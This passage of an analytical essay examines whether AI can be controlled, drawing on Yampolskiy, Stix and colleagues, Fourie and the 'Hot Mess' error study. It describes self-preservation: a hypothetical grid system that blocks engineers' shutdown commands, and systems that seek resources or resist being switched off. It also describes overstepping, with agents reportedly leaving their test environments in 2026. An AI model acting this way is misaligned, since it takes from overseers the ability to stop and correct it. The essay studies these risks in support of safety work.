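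His better argument is that advanced systems might be able to rewrite their own programs and store parts of them elsewhere, in which case people may lose the ability to stop or correct them. That would be a serious reason to doubt control even if no AI system had ever failed. Most of the systems on the list could not do these things, so their failures are poor evidence either way.

Yampolskiy also offers a paradox about an AI system that obeys every order literally. If someone orders it to disobey, obeying means disobeying, and disobeying also breaks the order. This proves that no system can carry out every order a person could give. That limit is no more worrying than a calculator's inability to divide by zero, because nobody needs that order carried out, and the person who gave it can still switch the machine off.

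A more practical worry comes from his example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" He describes four kinds of control, which differ in how freely the car interprets the order:

- Under **explicit** control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under **implicit** control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under **aligned** control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
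- Under **delegated** control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, having judged that a workout would be good for them.

The more the car uses its own judgement, the less control the passenger has, and Yampolskiy concludes that people can have protection or obedience but not a guarantee of both. He is right if a single rule covers every order, but a car can treat stopping differently from other orders. It can interpret ordinary requests sensibly and also have a red button that always stops it. The button will work less well for a system that can prevent people from pressing it, and in that case control again depends on what the system can do.

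### "Just an engineering challenge"

People who are more hopeful can argue in the opposite direction. Floridi and colleagues hold that when software fails, the cause is either a hardware fault or a design error. A writer named Baumann, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, says that designers have "complete freedom" in making artificial agents and that aligning them with their operators' goals is "just an engineering challenge". Put together, these ideas suggest that AI failures are designers' mistakes, that better engineering can remove mistakes, and that better engineering will therefore give people control. (Baumann is more careful than this, and put the chance of success at about 80 per cent after allowing for other people's doubts.)

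Developers do not have complete freedom in designing a trained model, because they choose the data, the objective and the training program, but not the weights. Also, not every failure is a designer's mistake. A technician can choose the wrong setting, and even an excellent model that learns from examples will get some cases wrong.

Even if every failure were a designer's mistake, designers might not be able to avoid them all. Engineers may be able to correct each fault once they know about it and still be unable to find all the faults beforehand, just as a publisher can correct any misprint somebody points out but cannot promise a long book without misprints. If some mistakes are unavoidable, tracing failures to designers does not show that AI can be controlled.

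A weaker version of the hopeful argument still holds. Engineers who cannot prevent every mistake may still build systems in which mistakes do limited harm, by adding independent checks, restricting what a system can reach and keeping a reliable way to switch it off. This approach relies more on stopping and correcting systems than on directing them. It also fits the phrase "engineering challenge", because engineers in other fields do much of their work assuming that parts will fail.

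Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk whom Yampolskiy quotes, says "impossible" can mean either that somebody has proved a thing impossible from stated assumptions or just "I can't see any way to do that". A list of failures supports at most the second meaning. But the lack of a proof that AI cannot be controlled does not show that it can be, and Yampolskiy fairly complains that nobody has proved that control is possible.

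### The man with the tiger

Yampolskiy's conclusion is hard to reconcile with blaming designers for everything their systems do, because it seems unfair to blame people for failing to do what nobody could have done. For example, if no developer can prevent an advanced model from deceiving a user, the deception itself is hardly the developer's fault.

The tension eases because developers who cannot control a model's every action can usually still decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards. Similarly, a man who keeps a tiger in his garden can't direct it or predict what it will do, but he chose to keep it and how high to build the fence. The less developers can control a model's behaviour, the more they have to answer for those decisions. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see no way to enforce a ban on general AI, but a company that cannot stop its competitors from building it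 can still choose not to build one itself.

If better engineering gives companies control over their AI systems, as the hopeful view holds, then companies that hold this view can't excuse a failure by saying that the model surprised them. A company that describes its product as fully under control to get permission to sell it can't consistently call it inherently unpredictable after someone gets hurt.

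### Whether losing control requires a malfunction

The international safety reports list loss of control among the risks from malfunctions. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, go further and hold that malfunction is a *necessary* condition for loss of control. On their account, an AI system becomes dangerous when it has enough ability, resources and permission to cause a loss of control, and a malfunction then triggers one. They divide malfunctions into *misalignment*, in which the system's goals, and therefore its actions, depart from what people intended, and *pure malfunction*, in which the system stops working as intended for some other reason.

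Suppose a company trains a system to run an electricity grid and scores it only on uninterrupted supply. Engineers sometimes need to cut the power to a district for repairs, but the system learns to block their commands because every cut lowers its score. Soon nobody can switch off a line, even though the system and every copy of it meet the specification perfectly.

People have lost control of the system although nothing has malfunctioned in the narrow sense used here, so it is a counterexample to the claim that loss of control requires a malfunction. It isn't a counterexample in Stix and colleagues' sense, because they count bad specification among the possible causes of misalignment, and the company did not intend to lock out its engineers. But their claim is then much less informative than it sounds, because if any departure from what people intended is a malfunction, the claim means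 little more than that people do not lose control on purpose.

Some people might deliberately build a system that keeps running and ignores everyone's commands, including their own. This seems to be a case of loss of control without a malfunction, since everything the system does is intended. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that harmful use may begin with a system "working exactly as intended", and that people could also lose their influence gradually by delegating more and more decisions. Stix and colleagues mention misuse as one way malfunctions could arise, but leave gradual disempowerment out of their study. They call loss of control without a malfunction "implausible", though not impossible.

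The category of pure malfunction also includes different kinds of failure. Stix and colleagues give the example of a fault that users found in the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. When asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. They attribute this to the string being so rare that the model never used it. Every sound copy of the model would share this flaw, so it is misdesign, not malfunction in the narrow sense. The difference matters for safety because a second copy can guard against a bad chip but not against a flaw that both copies have.

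Stix and colleagues are right, though, that solving alignment would not be enough. Faults of both sorts often stay unknown until they cause trouble, so nobody can prove in advance that a system is free of them. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the settings in which people use a system, the tools it can access and the actions it may take. For example, a system might be allowed to read posts on a social network but not to publish any. Such limits help people stop a system whether the trouble comes from a chip, a design or a specification, which is useful when nobody yet knows the cause.

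### Beds, resources and the debtor at the market

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues against treating some of the most feared AI behaviour as failure at all. An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any task, so many researchers expect advanced AI to seek them, although Fourie notes that the evidence so far is limited.

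The argument starts from Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*, meaning what must be so for a certain end to be achieved. Wood has no tendency to become a bed, but once a carpenter decides to make one, it has to be stable, roughly level and long enough. Similarly, if developers reward a system for long-range planning and then run it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to do its task, even though nobody asked for that. Fourie concludes that such goals "are not bugs" and that people should manage them rather than try to eliminate them.

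In Fourie's account, other instrumental behaviour comes about by accident. Aristotle's example is a man who goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet somebody who owes him money. An AI system's training, its users' requests and the computers it runs on can likewise combine in ways that nobody planned. Developers can foresee, at least in outline, a goal that follows from the task they set, but they can't list every chance combination.

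The design of a system that seeks resources for its task can be at fault even though, as Fourie rightly says, the system has not malfunctioned in the narrow sense. Under Floridi and colleagues' test, the design is at fault if a comparable product could avoid the harm, as with the gas oven that scorched the floor.

Fourie's own advice suggests that some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and self-protection, are avoidable. One proposal is to shorten the period over which a system plans, which would make these goals less necessary. If a system that plans one day ahead can book flights just as well as one that plans a year ahead, the longer horizon is a design fault. Fourie could reply that some jobs need long plans, so a shorter horizon would produce a worse product. That seems right for running a research programme but not for booking flights, so whether an instrumental goal is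 a fault depends on the job.

The means a system needs also depend on how people state its end. A system that must keep the lights on has a reason to resist being switched off. If its task is to keep the lights on while always letting the engineers switch it off, it would fail at the task by resisting. Fourie accepts that people should shape a system's ends and constraints in this way. Writing such a requirement is easier than training a model that reliably meets it.

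### A hot mess

If advanced AI does go wrong, it may pursue the wrong goal steadily or it may behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is of each kind. They used a standard formula from statistics:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from scatter, or variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

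Suppose a bridge is 100 metres long and somebody asks three models for its length many times.

| Answers, in metres | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 or 120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a steady direction.

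The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions. For the multiple-choice tests, they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities.

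Errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a result Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. Harder questions might explain this, since they lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent.

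Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

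Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* replies that error-incoherence is a share of the error and doesn't measure its size. A fourth model that outputs 99 or 101 metres has an error of only 1, but an error-incoherence of 1, the highest possible. Likewise, a superhuman system that pursued a bad goal with tiny random slips could count as very incoherent. The research team agreed in a response that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

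*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the comparison of long and short attempts. A long chain of reasoning may make more of the answer choices look plausible than a short one does. The scatter in the answers would then come from the questions, and we could learn little about the models from it. The Anthropic study does not rule this out.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the gap between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. Suppose the model that always says 110 metres learned from a survey that gave 108 because it wrongly included the approach ramps. Then 8 of the 10 metres of bias come from the specification, which corresponds to misspecification, and 2 come from the training, which corresponds roughly to misdesign. The formula also leaves out malfunction in the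 narrow sense, because the researchers studied the models themselves and did not look for damaged copies.

The tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe misspecification played no meaningful part in them, so the results can't show how often it occurs elsewhere. They expect misspecification to become the main source of error as more capable models reduce the others, and so they want more research on it. This expectation is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it.

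The division is useful for control because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent. Taking the majority of three answers raises this to about 90 per cent (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If it makes the same mistake every time, asking again doesn't help, but people can learn to expect the mistake and correct for it. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that averaging more answers reduced the variance but not the bias. They also warn that this is often impractical for a system that acts in the world. An action such as deleting a database can't be repeated to get a majority result.

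### Agents outside their test environments

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by acting on computers, had left the environments in which the companies were testing them. Malfunction, misdesign or misspecification could each explain how an agent got out. The fact that it got out therefore does not show whether the company had lost control or had built the test badly, though either could be true in a particular case.

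To classify such a case, investigators would first need to know what the testers asked for. If the testers told an agent to complete a task by any means and forgot to say that it must stay inside the test environment, the instructions were misspecified. If they clearly forbade it to leave and it left anyway, the fault may lie in how the developers trained it, and investigators would want to know whether the developers rewarded results without checking how the agent got them.

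The barrier needs a separate investigation. It may have been well designed but set up wrongly on one machine, which would be a malfunction, or it may have had a gap everywhere the company used it, which would be misdesign. A fault in the barrier would not rule out a fault in the agent, which was not supposed to leave even if it could. Repeating the test with a repaired barrier would show how often the agent tries to get out.

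To judge how much control the company had, one would still need to know whether the staff had expected the agent to try to leave, how long it was outside before anyone noticed, whether they could stop it at once, and whether the next version still tried to leave after they had retrained it.
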